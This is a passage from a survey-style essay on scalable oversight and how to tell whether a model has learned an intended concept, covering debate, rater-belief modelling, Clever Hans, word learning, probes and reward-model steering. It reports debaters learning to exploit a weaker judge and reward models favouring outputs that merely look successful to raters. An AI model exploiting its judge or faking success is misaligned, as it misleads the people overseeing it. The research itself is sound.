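Training debaters on a judge's verdicts gives them an incentive to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as judge, the debaters became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate reduced this kind of exploitation compared with ordinary feedback from an AI judge. Debate therefore seems to make judges harder to fool, but a policy trained hard enough against them can still learn to fool them.

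### What one correct verdict establishes

The third row of the table shows whether a correction carries over to other questions. In the debate on supersonic aircraft, for example, a judge might start out believing that the aircraft never existed, and so that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. The debate might convince her that the policy restricted an existing market. The researchers then asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If she had given up her general belief, she should say that it was a commercial flight.

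Carro and colleagues say the benefit transfers to related questions, but their experiment gives no real evidence of this. The average rose by about 8 points, with a p-value of 1.0 (presumably after correcting for the number of tests). The group was probably too small to detect a modest effect, so the result doesn't rule out transfer either. A judge who gets the debated question right may have changed her view of the whole subject, or may just have found one argument convincing.

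The same uncertainty affects a model that learns from the verdicts. A correct verdict rules out only the concepts that would have led to a different verdict in that case. When a debate exposes an empty hand that unaided raters would have approved, the corrected label counts against *looks grasped to a rater*, but not against *looks grasped to a rater who has heard the debate*, which leads to the same label as *being grasped*. When a clip is easy for both raters and debaters, the correct label rules out neither of these rival concepts. A hundred verdicts on hard cases could therefore be more informative than a million on easy ones.

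Better debates would bring the remaining rival closer to the truth, perhaps close enough for many purposes. In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues assume that assistants trained through debate or similar methods are honest and do as much science as their resources allow. They still see a possible gap, because training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than explaining it. A network might predict how proteins fold long before anyone had the resources to build a model that explains why a particular protein folds that way. The predictor could then use a fact that no debate had uncovered, and a reporter that gave the conclusion of the best available debate would say that the diamond was safe.

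This objection applies to systems that know far more than people can learn, even with the systems' help. The case of the empty hand involved no such knowledge. Any debater who mentioned the gap between the hand and the object would have given the judge something to look for.

### Reinterpreting a mistaken verdict

Instead of helping the rater to see the truth, we could try to work out what she believed and reinterpret her feedback. If she praises an empty hand because she thinks it is holding a ball, then what she values is *holding a ball*, and training should reward that. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea. Lang's earlier work on partial observation described a rater's beliefs as probabilities over complete courses of events. The new theory describes them more simply, as a list of the features she thinks she has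 seen:

her score = the sum, over all features, of (how much of the feature she believes is there) × (how much she values it)

true value = the sum, over all features, of (how much of the feature is really there) × (how much she values it)

If we know what she believed in each case, we can use her scores to solve for how much she values each feature, and then calculate the true values.

One of their examples concerns computer code, illustrated here with made-up scores. A rater gives 1 point to a valid program that she thinks is safe, but she has missed a security flaw in it. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her scores are compatible with any attitude to flaws, even liking them. Now suppose she spots a flaw in another valid program and gives it −4. Since validity is worth 1, a flaw must be worth −5. The first program should therefore also have scored −4, although she never found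 out that her score of 1 was wrong.

Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater has at some time believed she saw. She can be wrong about many cases, as long as her beliefs vary enough to show how she values each feature.

Prior knowledge can make up for some missing variety. In another example, a hand has to press a button on a grid of four squares, and the rater sees the grid only from one side. Even if we assume that she cares only about what the hand presses, her feedback leaves her values partly undetermined. It determines them completely if we also assume that she values a scene the same when it is rotated or mirrored.

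The theory has a serious limitation as a way to certify a *concept*. To correct the first program's score, somebody has to know that the program contains a flaw and that the rater missed it. Anyone who can tell this for every program already has a test for flaws, and learns from the rater only how bad she thinks a flaw is. That is useful when people's priorities are in doubt, but the robot's raters clearly preferred a real grasp, and the difficulty was getting a network to recognise one.

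Lang and Forré therefore look for a model of beliefs that doesn't require anyone to list the features. They prove that a richer description is enough if it can express everything the true one can and the rater's scores still leave no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal activations of a very capable network as the features, since researchers have often found human concepts represented there in a simple form. A second network would stand in for the rater. It could be the same network instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. Engineers would learn a reward from the second network's activations and the rater's scores, then apply it to the first network's activations.

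The proposal is untested, and Lang and Forré call the imitation of the rater's beliefs its most speculative part. A network told to think like a person might change what it writes without changing what it represents. The guarantee also assumes that raters give exact scores, and it no longer holds in general if they only make comparisons. The first network must also already represent the intended concept, which researchers would have to check by other means, such as probes that read a property from its activations.

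### When a program can check the concept

For a few concepts, a definition written in advance can replace the rater. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from fixed rules. If the checker works properly, anything it accepts is a valid proof of the theorem as written.

A proof checker also removes much of the need to know which concept a model has learned. A model that writes proofs might have learned a concept that differs from validity and later write a bad proof. The checker will reject that proof, so people can rely on each accepted proof without trusting the model. With the grasping robot, people had to trust the reward model because they had no such check to run on every clip.

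But the checker can't verify that the formal theorem expresses what the mathematician meant. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so its subtraction gives 0 whenever ordinary subtraction would give a negative number, and Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is valid, but someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will misunderstand what it proves. Lean's subtraction agrees with ordinary subtraction only when the result isn't negative, much as quus agrees with plus only for small enough numbers.

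Tests of computer programs fall further short of proof because they check only particular inputs. Elasky and colleagues used a programming benchmark with improved tests because more incorrect programs passed the original ones. Their visual puzzles had a more precise standard, since an answer had to match a hidden grid exactly, but each grid defines success for only one puzzle.

Most concepts with a complete formal definition, such as a legal move in chess or a list in alphabetical order, belong to mathematics or to systems that people invented. We could try to define grasping formally by counting an object as grasped when sensors on opposing fingertips both register at least 2 newtons. A program could check that in every case, but a robot could pass by pressing its fingertips together with nothing between them.

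## How animals, children and models are tested for a concept

In 1904 a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, Wilhelm von Osten, was showing visitors a horse named Hans that appeared to add, count people and windows, spell words from a table of letters, and know which day of the week a date fell on. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, and von Osten rewarded him with bread and carrots. Hans also answered other people, sometimes when von Osten wasn't there.

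That September, thirteen people formed a commission to look for tricks. They included a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. While Hans worked, different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands. They all agreed that von Osten wasn't using tricks, and they thought they had also ruled out unintentional signals of any familiar kind. They didn't claim that Hans could think, though many people believed they had.

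Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst then ran a different kind of test. In *Clever Hans*, he describes asking the same sort of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did.

| Task | Correct when nobody knew the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
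| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

In the addition test, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the ear of the horse, Hans, so only Hans could have known the total. In the card test, Hans tapped 14 times for an 8 that von Osten couldn't see, and 8 times once von Osten had seen it.

Hans evidently needed to see the questioner. When large blinders hid the questioner from him, he gave 2 correct answers out of 35. When he wore the blinders but could still see the questioner, he was right in 89% of 56 tests, so the blinders themselves hadn't confused him. Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, then jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw the jerk. The questioners didn't know they were doing this, and neither did Pfungst until he studied his own movements. He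 could then get any answer from Hans by moving his head, without asking a question.

Von Osten believed he had already tested his horse Hans for understanding, because Hans correctly answered problems he had never practised. But the questioner knew the answer to each new problem too, so Hans would tap the same number of times whether he worked out the answer or stopped when the questioner's head moved. Either way, he was rewarded with bread and carrots. Testing him with more problems and more questioners would not have distinguished the two explanations as long as the questioners knew the answers.

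### Why children need so few examples

Children often learn what "dog" means from very few examples, without tests like Pfungst's. They can do this partly because they tend to assume that a new word names a whole object and applies to other things of the same kind, which excludes rival concepts such as Quine's undetached rabbit parts from the start. They also use evidence about the speaker. In experiments in the early 1990s, Dare Baldwin found that toddlers who heard a new word while playing with one toy checked which toy the adult was looking at and attached the word to that one.

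Conversation also helps children learn concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) describes the psychologist Susan Carey's theory that a child first learns a word as a placeholder and gradually fills in its meaning. The paper also emphasises that people keep adjusting their concepts to each other as they talk. Counting the examples a child has seen therefore understates the information the child gets, because an example comes with the speaker's gaze, the situation in which the word is used and a chance of later correction.

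Shared assumptions can still leave a word with several possible meanings. If someone points at a dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean *dalmatian*, *dog* or *animal*, all of which are natural concepts. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum studied how people choose between such meanings. They taught adults and young children made-up words with either one example or three. The three examples could be dalmatians, different dogs or different animals. Learners then picked out other feps from 24 objects, made up of two more dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals and sixteen vegetables and vehicles.

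After seeing one dalmatian labeled "fep", adults usually picked the other dogs as well. After three dalmatians, they mostly picked only dalmatians, and children narrowed the word in the same way. The three examples are consistent with "fep" meaning *dog*, but it would then be a suspicious coincidence that all three were dalmatians.

Xu and Tenenbaum explained this with the *size principle*. Suppose a teacher draws n examples at random from the things a word applies to, and may draw the same one twice. If all n fall under a given concept, then

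P(the examples | the concept) = (1 / number of things under the concept)^n

Suppose the set contains 100 dogs, 10 of them dalmatians. The probability of drawing three particular dalmatians is (1/10)³ if the word means *dalmatian* and (1/100)³ if it means *dog*, so the three examples favour *dalmatian* by 1,000 to 1. One dalmatian would favour it by only 10 to 1. A learner who initially thought *dog* 50 times as likely would still prefer *dog* by 5 to 1 after the first dalmatian, but prefer *dalmatian* by 20 to 1 after the third.

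The same arithmetic favours *these three dalmatians and nothing else* even more strongly. That concept covers three animals, so it gives the examples a probability of (1/3)³, or 1 in 27, which is 37 times their probability under *dalmatian*. Learners ignore it because they hardly ever expect a common word to mean such a thing. A learner can use the size principle to choose between concepts they already take seriously, but they need their prior expectations to rule out quus-like ones. The principle favours the *intended* concept only if teacher and learner share those expectations.

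The inference also depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone picks three animals blindly, they happen to be dalmatians, and each is then labelled a fep, the labels would be the same whether *fep* meant *dalmatian* or *dog*, so the size of the concept no longer matters. In another 2007 study, *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning*, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people notice the difference. The teacher chose all three examples in one condition, while in the other the teacher chose the first and the learner chose two more for the teacher to label. Children and adults interpreted the word more narrowly when the teacher had chosen all three, as the theory predicts.

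Spencer and colleagues reported in 2011 that the effect disappeared when learners saw the examples one after another. Lewis and Frank ran twelve further experiments with 600 people, published in 2018, and found that the effect survived such changes in timing but depended on the order of the one-example and three-example trials. So people seem to reason about why a teacher picked the examples, but less consistently than the formula predicts.

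### Whether preference data work like a teacher's examples

A reward model's training data resemble the condition in which the learner chose the examples, because the policy produces the clips and the rater only responds to them. The training loss also depends only on which clip the rater picked from a given pair, not on how the pair was produced.

To illustrate what this loses, suppose there are 100 possible scenes in which the hand really holds the object, and 10 more in which it only appears to. A teacher who draws her examples at random from the real grasps never shows a fake. By the size principle, each example favours *being grasped* over *looking grasped* by 110 to 100, and 50 examples favour it by about 117 to 1. The absence of fakes would therefore be evidence, but only for a learner that could tell the two kinds of scene apart, for instance with sensors in the fingertips.

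If preference data contains no outputs that fake a grasp of the concept, the policy may just not have discovered them yet. Once it does, the raters they fool will approve them, and the feedback will favour appearing to grasp the concept over grasping it. Demonstrations people write or perform for a model are closer to a teacher's examples, but the usual training on demonstrations doesn't apply the size principle either, which favours the narrowest concept that fits the examples.

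We can also rely less on shared expectations with a network than with a child. Even a network trained on human writing may not ignore the concepts that a child ignores, so we have to test whether it does.

### People and models learning the same rules

One way to test for a concept is to give people and models the same new concepts to learn. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, took their task from a 2016 study in which Piantadosi and colleagues taught people a made-up adjective, "wudsy". The learner saw a set of one to five objects of varying size, colour and shape, said which were wudsy, and then saw the correct labels. Each learner did this for 25 sets, or about 75 objects. The study used 112 rules for which objects were wudsy. Of these, 34 depended only on an object's own features, such as *blue or small*. The other 78 needed quantifiers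 such as "all" or "some", typically because they involved the rest of the set, such as *the only blue object*. The language models got the objects as text.

By the last quarter of the objects, the best models were about as accurate as people. On the simpler rules, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% correctly and people 93.2%. On the other rules, GPT-4 labelled 73.7% correctly, compared with 78.4% for Gemma 7B, a small open model, and 79.2% for people.

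Then Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time it labelled a set. On the simpler rules, its accuracy was now 93.4%, almost exactly the human figure. Its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, so it seems to have been using the rules it stated. But only 44.1% of its final rules fitted every label it had seen. For *blue or small*, it stated "small (triangle or rectangle)", which got 30% of the known labels wrong. On the harder rules, its final rule was never correct.

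In one of the harder cases, an object was wudsy if it was the only blue circle in its set. GPT-4's rule, "small blue circle", agreed with 98% of the labels. Agreement would have stayed high on more random sets. A set containing only a large blue circle would have exposed the difference, because that circle is wudsy by the true rule but not by GPT-4's.

The simpler rules left less room for rivals partly because they had fewer possible cases. Three sizes, three colours and three shapes make 27 kinds of object. Seventy-five random objects would on average leave only one or two kinds unseen, so the labels would show how a rule about an object's own features applies to nearly every kind. But there are at least 100,000 possible sets of up to five objects, and each learner saw 25.

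We don't know which rules the people had learned. Piantadosi and colleagues asked them, but the participants' descriptions were much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be applying. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also have combined simple features into makeshift rules, in which case they would have failed the same test.

The researchers therefore compared mistakes, because two learners with different rules can get equally many objects right but are unlikely to go wrong on the same objects at the same points in the sequence. They fine-tuned Gemma on people's answers and tested it on new lists of objects. Its answers accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, object by object. A version fine-tuned on the correct labels was more accurate, reaching 92.7% by the last quarter, but its answers accounted for only 57.6% of the variation. The match with people also held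 for 20 rules left out of the fine-tuning, but not for two rules that picked out objects with the majority or minority colour, an idea that none of the training rules had used.

This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn some concepts as people do. But the model needed special training on human responses, and the resemblance extended only to new rules made from familiar parts.

### Tests that were made for people

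Schools rely on much shorter tests. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can add might set five sums, including two that involve carrying. Teachers don't include a sum to detect pupils who mean quus, because no pupils do. The test works because the teacher knows which mistakes children commonly make, and each of those mistakes gives a wrong answer on at least one sum.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a test of whether people understand a concept is also valid for models. It treats an understanding of a concept as a way of sorting every possible case. A set of questions is enough to test people if, given the ways people might misunderstand the concept, anyone who answers them all correctly must have the right understanding. The paper calls a smallest such set a *keystone*. The same questions are a valid test for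 a model only if models misunderstand the concept in the ways people do. A model with some other misunderstanding might answer every question correctly and still be wrong in cases that no human with those answers would get wrong, which the paper calls *potemkin understanding*.

Requiring a model's misunderstandings to resemble ours is slightly stricter than necessary. It is enough that each of them leads to a wrong answer on the test, but someone would have to know what the misunderstandings are to check that.

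The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and the researchers then asked them to apply the ones they had defined correctly. The potemkin rate is the error rate on these tasks, scaled so that 1 means guessing. It was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example, which is an error rate of about 27% on yes-or-no questions, and 0.40 for both producing and editing examples. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Models also sometimes produced an example and later denied that it was one.

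These results show that a good definition is poor evidence that a model will apply a concept correctly. They may not show a failure peculiar to models. Calling the definition a keystone assumes that people who can define a concept will almost always apply it correctly, but plenty of students can define a Nash equilibrium and fail to find one. Without potemkin rates for people on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the models' 0.55 rate is distinctively non-human. Some of the literary judgements are also debatable, so a disagreement with the answer key isn't always a mistake.

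An error could also be a slip, as when Smith forgets to carry. Language models read text in chunks that hide letters and sounds, so a bad rhyme may reflect trouble with sounds rather than a strange idea of rhyming. The seven models are also old, so their rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for the models of late 2026. The condition on valid tests still holds because it doesn't depend on the rates.

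### Forming a rule and applying it

A test can distinguish having a rule from being able to carry it out. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) start from Kripke's quus and argue that good performance on familiar cases, or on a few unfamiliar ones, doesn't establish that a model has learned the rule. They began with addition, where the right answer is always known, training language models on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length and then testing them on slightly longer numbers.

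| Model and training | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with number features | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
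| Qwen3-0.6B, with digit columns | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, with number features | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The "number features" rows add numerical information to the model's representation of each number. The "digit columns" row gives the model information about which digits line up, but not about adding or carrying.

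This looks very much like quus, with the boundary at the edge of the training data instead of at 57. Barman and colleagues reason that a model that had learned addition would get gradually worse on longer numbers, and that a sudden collapse suggests it had learned something tied to the lengths it had seen. But a longer sum requires the model to keep track of more digits as well as apply the rule to them. In the last Qwen row, marking the columns raised accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to 34.2% without supplying any of the rule, which suggests that keeping track was a large part of the difficulty. The researchers accept that their experiments don't fully separate keeping track of the digits from applying the rule. Someone who can add perfectly well might also fail at 24 digits if they couldn't write the numbers in columns.

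In their next, more discriminating experiment, they took 214 school maths problems and wrote a partner for each, with a new story and new numbers but the same structure. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, uses 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. A model was given a letter for each quantity and first had to write the formula for Janet's income, (a − b − c) × d. In a separate step, it had to use its own formula to work out the laboratory's income, which is $3,485.

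Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved nearly the same share of the laboratory problems directly, 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formula, the larger model got 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%.

The formulas are useful evidence because the researchers checked them by algebra, which can show that a formula is correct for every number. No list of answers could establish that. But a model may write a formula that rules out quus and then compute something else. When the largest number in a problem had 13 digits, Llama-3.1-70B still wrote correct formulas more than 85% of the time, but its correct answers fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. Qwen3-32B had 191 correct formulas in each condition, and it used them correctly 181 times with ordinary numbers and 90 times with the huge ones. It did about as badly on the huge numbers when the researchers gave it the quantities and didn't ask for a formula,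 so its errors presumably came from long multiplication and not from the structure of the problem. None of the models had a calculator, and the researchers switched off Qwen's extended thinking.

Researchers testing ten models on geometry gave them the rule and asked them to show their working. The models answered 500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether three points lie on a line. The researchers then checked the working behind every correct answer.

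| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound working |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 37.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.2% | 3.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8% | 0.2% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.6% | 0.0% |

OLMo and the 8-billion-parameter Llama score almost the same when only their answers are graded, but Llama scores about twice as high when the reasoning has to be sound. The correct answer to half the questions was yes, so a model could score 50% without using any geometry.

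Even sound working is only what the model wrote, and that can have little to do with how it reached its answer. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave models a step-by-step rule for addition and told them to record the state of the calculation after every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct record. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 for the result digit at every step and ended with a record that gives 100,000, but it still gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its recorded steps. It was therefore adding by some method other than the one it appeared to be following.

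These results do not show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do, because the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters and none of the models could use tools. Researchers can run the same tests on any model.

### What a passed test excludes

Pfungst's test settled whether the horse understood the question or was watching someone who knew the answer, because the two explanations predicted different results. A case in which both explanations predict the same result doesn't help decide between them. Suppose a reward model that tracks real grasps would give a low score 95% of the time to an empty hand that appears to hold the object, and one that tracks appearances would do so 5% of the time. A low score then multiplies the odds that the model tracks real grasps by 19. A high score for an ordinary grasp leaves the odds unchanged, because both models would give it.

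Interpreting a failure also requires a comparison. Hans might have failed in blinders because they frightened him, but he did well in blinders when he could see the questioner, which rules that out. The tests on longer sums lack such a control, so the collapse on them is weaker evidence about the rule than it appears.

The test must also actually remove the cue. Before Pfungst got his large blinders, von Osten supplied small ones, and in 39 of 108 tests it was unclear whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was right in 72% of those unclear cases. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans couldn't see, which put his accuracy without seeing the questioner at about 53%, and a newspaper reported that he could answer in blinders.

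Passing a test is evidence only against explanations under which the subject would have failed. When Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans on the calendar, the questioner didn't know the answers, but Hans still got 4 of 14 right. The groom was present and knew those four. Even if Hans had answered all 14 correctly, the test would have ruled out only cues from the questioner, not cues from the groom. Similarly, a reward model that gives an empty hand a low score after seeing it from a second camera might still be tracking whether the object looks grasped from both cameras, rather than whether it is grasped. Changing an answer's length while keeping its content tests for a preference for length, but a preference for confidence could go undetected.

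The tester doesn't have to guess the exact cue. Stumpf expected to find something like a faint whisper through the nose, and he doubted that a horse could see movements that a circus manager missed. Testing the horse with a questioner who didn't know the answer still worked, because it excluded every cue that depended on somebody present knowing it. For human feedback, the nearest equivalent is a case in which the truth is known independently and the raters would get it wrong. If the model gives the true answer, that counts against the hypothesis that it learned *what raters believe*, and against every other rival that depends on the raters' opinion, including those nobody has thought of. Such cases are hard to find for the questions on which people most need a model's help.

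### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues argue that developers should make sure a model shares people's concepts before they try to give it people's values. They mention young children who think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. Such a child could care about fair shares as much as any adult and still disagree with the adult about which shares were fair. If the adult only says "that's not fair", the child can't tell whether the complaint is about the amounts or about greed.

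Comparing two outputs has the same defect. When a rater rejects an answer, the model may have misclassified it, or classified it correctly but ranked the wrong thing higher. Rane and colleagues point out that RLHF works on behaviour, and that nobody knows exactly how the resulting changes affect a model's concepts or whether they make those concepts more human-like.

In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built a classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. They deliberately chose training photographs with snow behind every wolf, to see whether people would notice the fault. The example illustrates the danger of a model learning the wrong concept, but because the fault was planned, it isn't evidence of how common such faults are.

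The claim that concepts must be taught before value judgments is probably too strong. Children learn what "fair" means partly by quarrelling over who got more, and it is hard to see how anyone could fully teach the concept of cruelty before teaching that cruelty is bad. Teaching the concept first makes more sense for concepts such as *wolf*, *amount of juice* or *being grasped*, which people can agree on even when they want different things. For these concepts, a developer can ask a model to sort cases before asking which outcome is better. More feedback about fairness is the wrong way to correct a model that sorts glasses of juice by height instead of by the amount they hold.

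Rane and colleagues aim to make talking with an AI system functionally equivalent to talking with a person. They suggest combining language with vision, touch and other senses, and letting people and models adjust their understanding through conversation. Both would help by giving people more evidence to judge from. But equivalence in conversation is still equivalence in behaviour, which doesn't require having the concept. The horse Hans behaved as if he could add as long as the people around him knew the answers.

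## Evidence from inside the model

Pfungst could only observe Hans's behavior, but anyone who has a network's weights can also record its activations, the numbers each layer computes from its input and passes to the next. These can differ between two networks that produce the same output. In 2025 Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some had evolved on a website where visitors picked the pictures they liked and the software varied them. The others had been trained in the ordinary way to copy the finished pictures. Both drew the same skull, but changing one number in an evolved network might open the skull's mouth, while a similar change in a trained network tended to distort the whole picture.

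Two reward models could give the same scores to all 900 clips, one based on the grip and the other on how the hand looks. A behavioural test can distinguish them only if someone thinks of a clip on which they disagree. Looking inside the models might show what each score depends on before anyone has thought of such a clip.

Internal evidence can't help when the network's input lacks the relevant information. If a real grasp and an empty hand produce identical pixels, they also produce identical activations in every layer. Internal evidence is more useful when the input does separate the two cases, as with a reward model that reads the positions of the hand and the object, or a language model that reads a detailed description.

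### When an internal state represents a grasp

The language model BERT might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher might suggest that it mistakenly represented "waltzes" as a verb. Testing this explanation requires a criterion for when something inside BERT represents a word as a verb. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

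Suppose a reward model takes positions as input and some of its activations seem to represent *grasped*. The information condition is met if someone could tell from those activations whether the hand holds the object. The use condition is met if the score depends on that information. The third condition, which Harding calls misrepresentation, is met if the activations could indicate a grip when the hand is empty, causing the rest of the network to respond as if the hand held the object.

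Something can carry information without being part of a cognitive system. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes. A network's activations can also vary closely with some fact about the world without the later layers using them.

The requirement that a representation can be in error is more controversial. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends it with the example of a network that compares pairs of faces. If the network answers wrongly because an internal state indicates that two different expressions are the same, it is natural to call that state a misrepresentation, and this helps to explain the wrong answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so a test for representations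 needn't include the possibility of error. It also objects that Harding's conditions hold only relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general.

This dependence on the task is the most important part of Harding's account for certification. Her test for an error is whether correcting the state would improve the output, and what counts as an improvement depends on the task. If the task is to predict what raters choose, a high score for the empty hand is a success, and the state behind it correctly represents *looking grasped*. If the task is to score real grasps, the same activations misrepresent *being grasped*. Teleological accounts of content faced the same choice between what the engineers wanted and what training rewarded, and we cannot make that choice by measuring the activations.

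### What a probe can show

The usual way to look for information is to train a probe. Researchers run the network on labelled clips, record the activations, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from them. They then test the classifier on new clips. Harding measures the information with a standard formula:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is whether the object is held, h is the activations, H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty after. If half the clips show real grasps, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected penalty on new clips can't be lower than H(Z | h), so if that penalty is 0.2 bits per clip, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about Z. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence, because the activations may contain the information in a form this kind of probe can't extract.

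A powerful probe can also succeed when the network itself hasn't computed the concept. Early layers preserve nearly everything about the input, so a large probe could use the positions of the fingers and the object to compute whether they touch. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for one version of this problem. They gave each kind of input an arbitrary label and trained a probe of the same design on those labels. If the probe can learn arbitrary labels, it is capable of memorising, and its success with the real labels is weaker evidence about the network.

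Neither precaution helps if the labels are wrong. If raters label the clips using the view from one camera, the best probe is one that detects *looks grasped to the raters*, just as a reporter trained on human conclusions may copy those conclusions. Correct labels aren't enough either if the objects that look held are exactly the ones that are held. A probe for the grip and a probe for the appearance would then have identical training data, so the researcher couldn't tell from that data which one they had found.

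### Changing the state

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Harding calls an ideal version of this an *ablate* intervention. It makes every plausible probe less certain about the property in question and leaves the probes' predictions about all other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information.

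Erasing a concept from a model should change its output in the expected way, not just change it. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. After an intervention that removes information about singular and plural, it should give each about 50%. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output has changed a great deal, but the model still represents the subject as singular. The intervention must have damaged something else, such as information about tense. Similarly, if erasing the supposed grip state makes a reward model give low scores to everything, we have probably broken the model and learned little about grips.

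To test for misrepresentation, we would change the state to what it should have been. For the sentence about waltzes, we would shift BERT's activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, this supports the original explanation. For the empty hand, we would shift the activations towards "not held" and see whether the score falls to the level of other empty hands.

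Real interventions only approximate this ideal. The simplest is to run the network on a second input and copy some of its activations into the first run. If the two inputs differ only in the grip, this is meant to change only the grip state. But as Harding points out, it assumes that the network represents the second input correctly, which is part of what we are trying to find out.

Another method is to train a linear probe, remove the activation directions it relies on, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. A nonlinear probe may still recover the property, and the removed directions may have carried other information too. A third method is to adjust the activations step by step until a probe's prediction changes. Harding suggests penalising any step that changes the predictions of probes for other properties, but researchers can do this only for properties they have thought of.

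The other property that matters most here is *looking grasped*, which is hard to hold fixed because it nearly always accompanies the grip. Harding recommends finding inputs that have one property without the other and running the interventions on those. If nobody can separate the two, she accepts that it may be indeterminate which one the network represents. So the second camera is still necessary. But with the internal method, a few clips from that camera might be enough to find the two states, and researchers could then check which one drives the score in ordinary clips that have no second view.

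### Suppressing a preference for formatting

A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activations into thousands of candidate features, and unlike a probe, it doesn't require anyone to name a property in advance. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, one per feature and nearly all zero for any one word, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of too many nonzero numbers. People then guess what each feature means from the texts that activate it most. One feature found this way responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

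Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used such features to reduce reward models' preference for formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same words, but only one had headings, bullet points and bold text. They looked for features that were consistently more active for the formatted version and picked the best ten. Whenever the reward model scored an answer, they set those ten features to zero and passed the rebuilt activations to the next layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

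The test used the RM-Bench benchmark, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones in different styles. The table averages the results for six reward models, all built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Comparison | Before | After suppressing ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has the better formatting (easy) | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Both answers have the same formatting (normal) | 74.2% | 73.1% |
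| Wrong answer has the better formatting (hard) | 46.2% | 53.5% |

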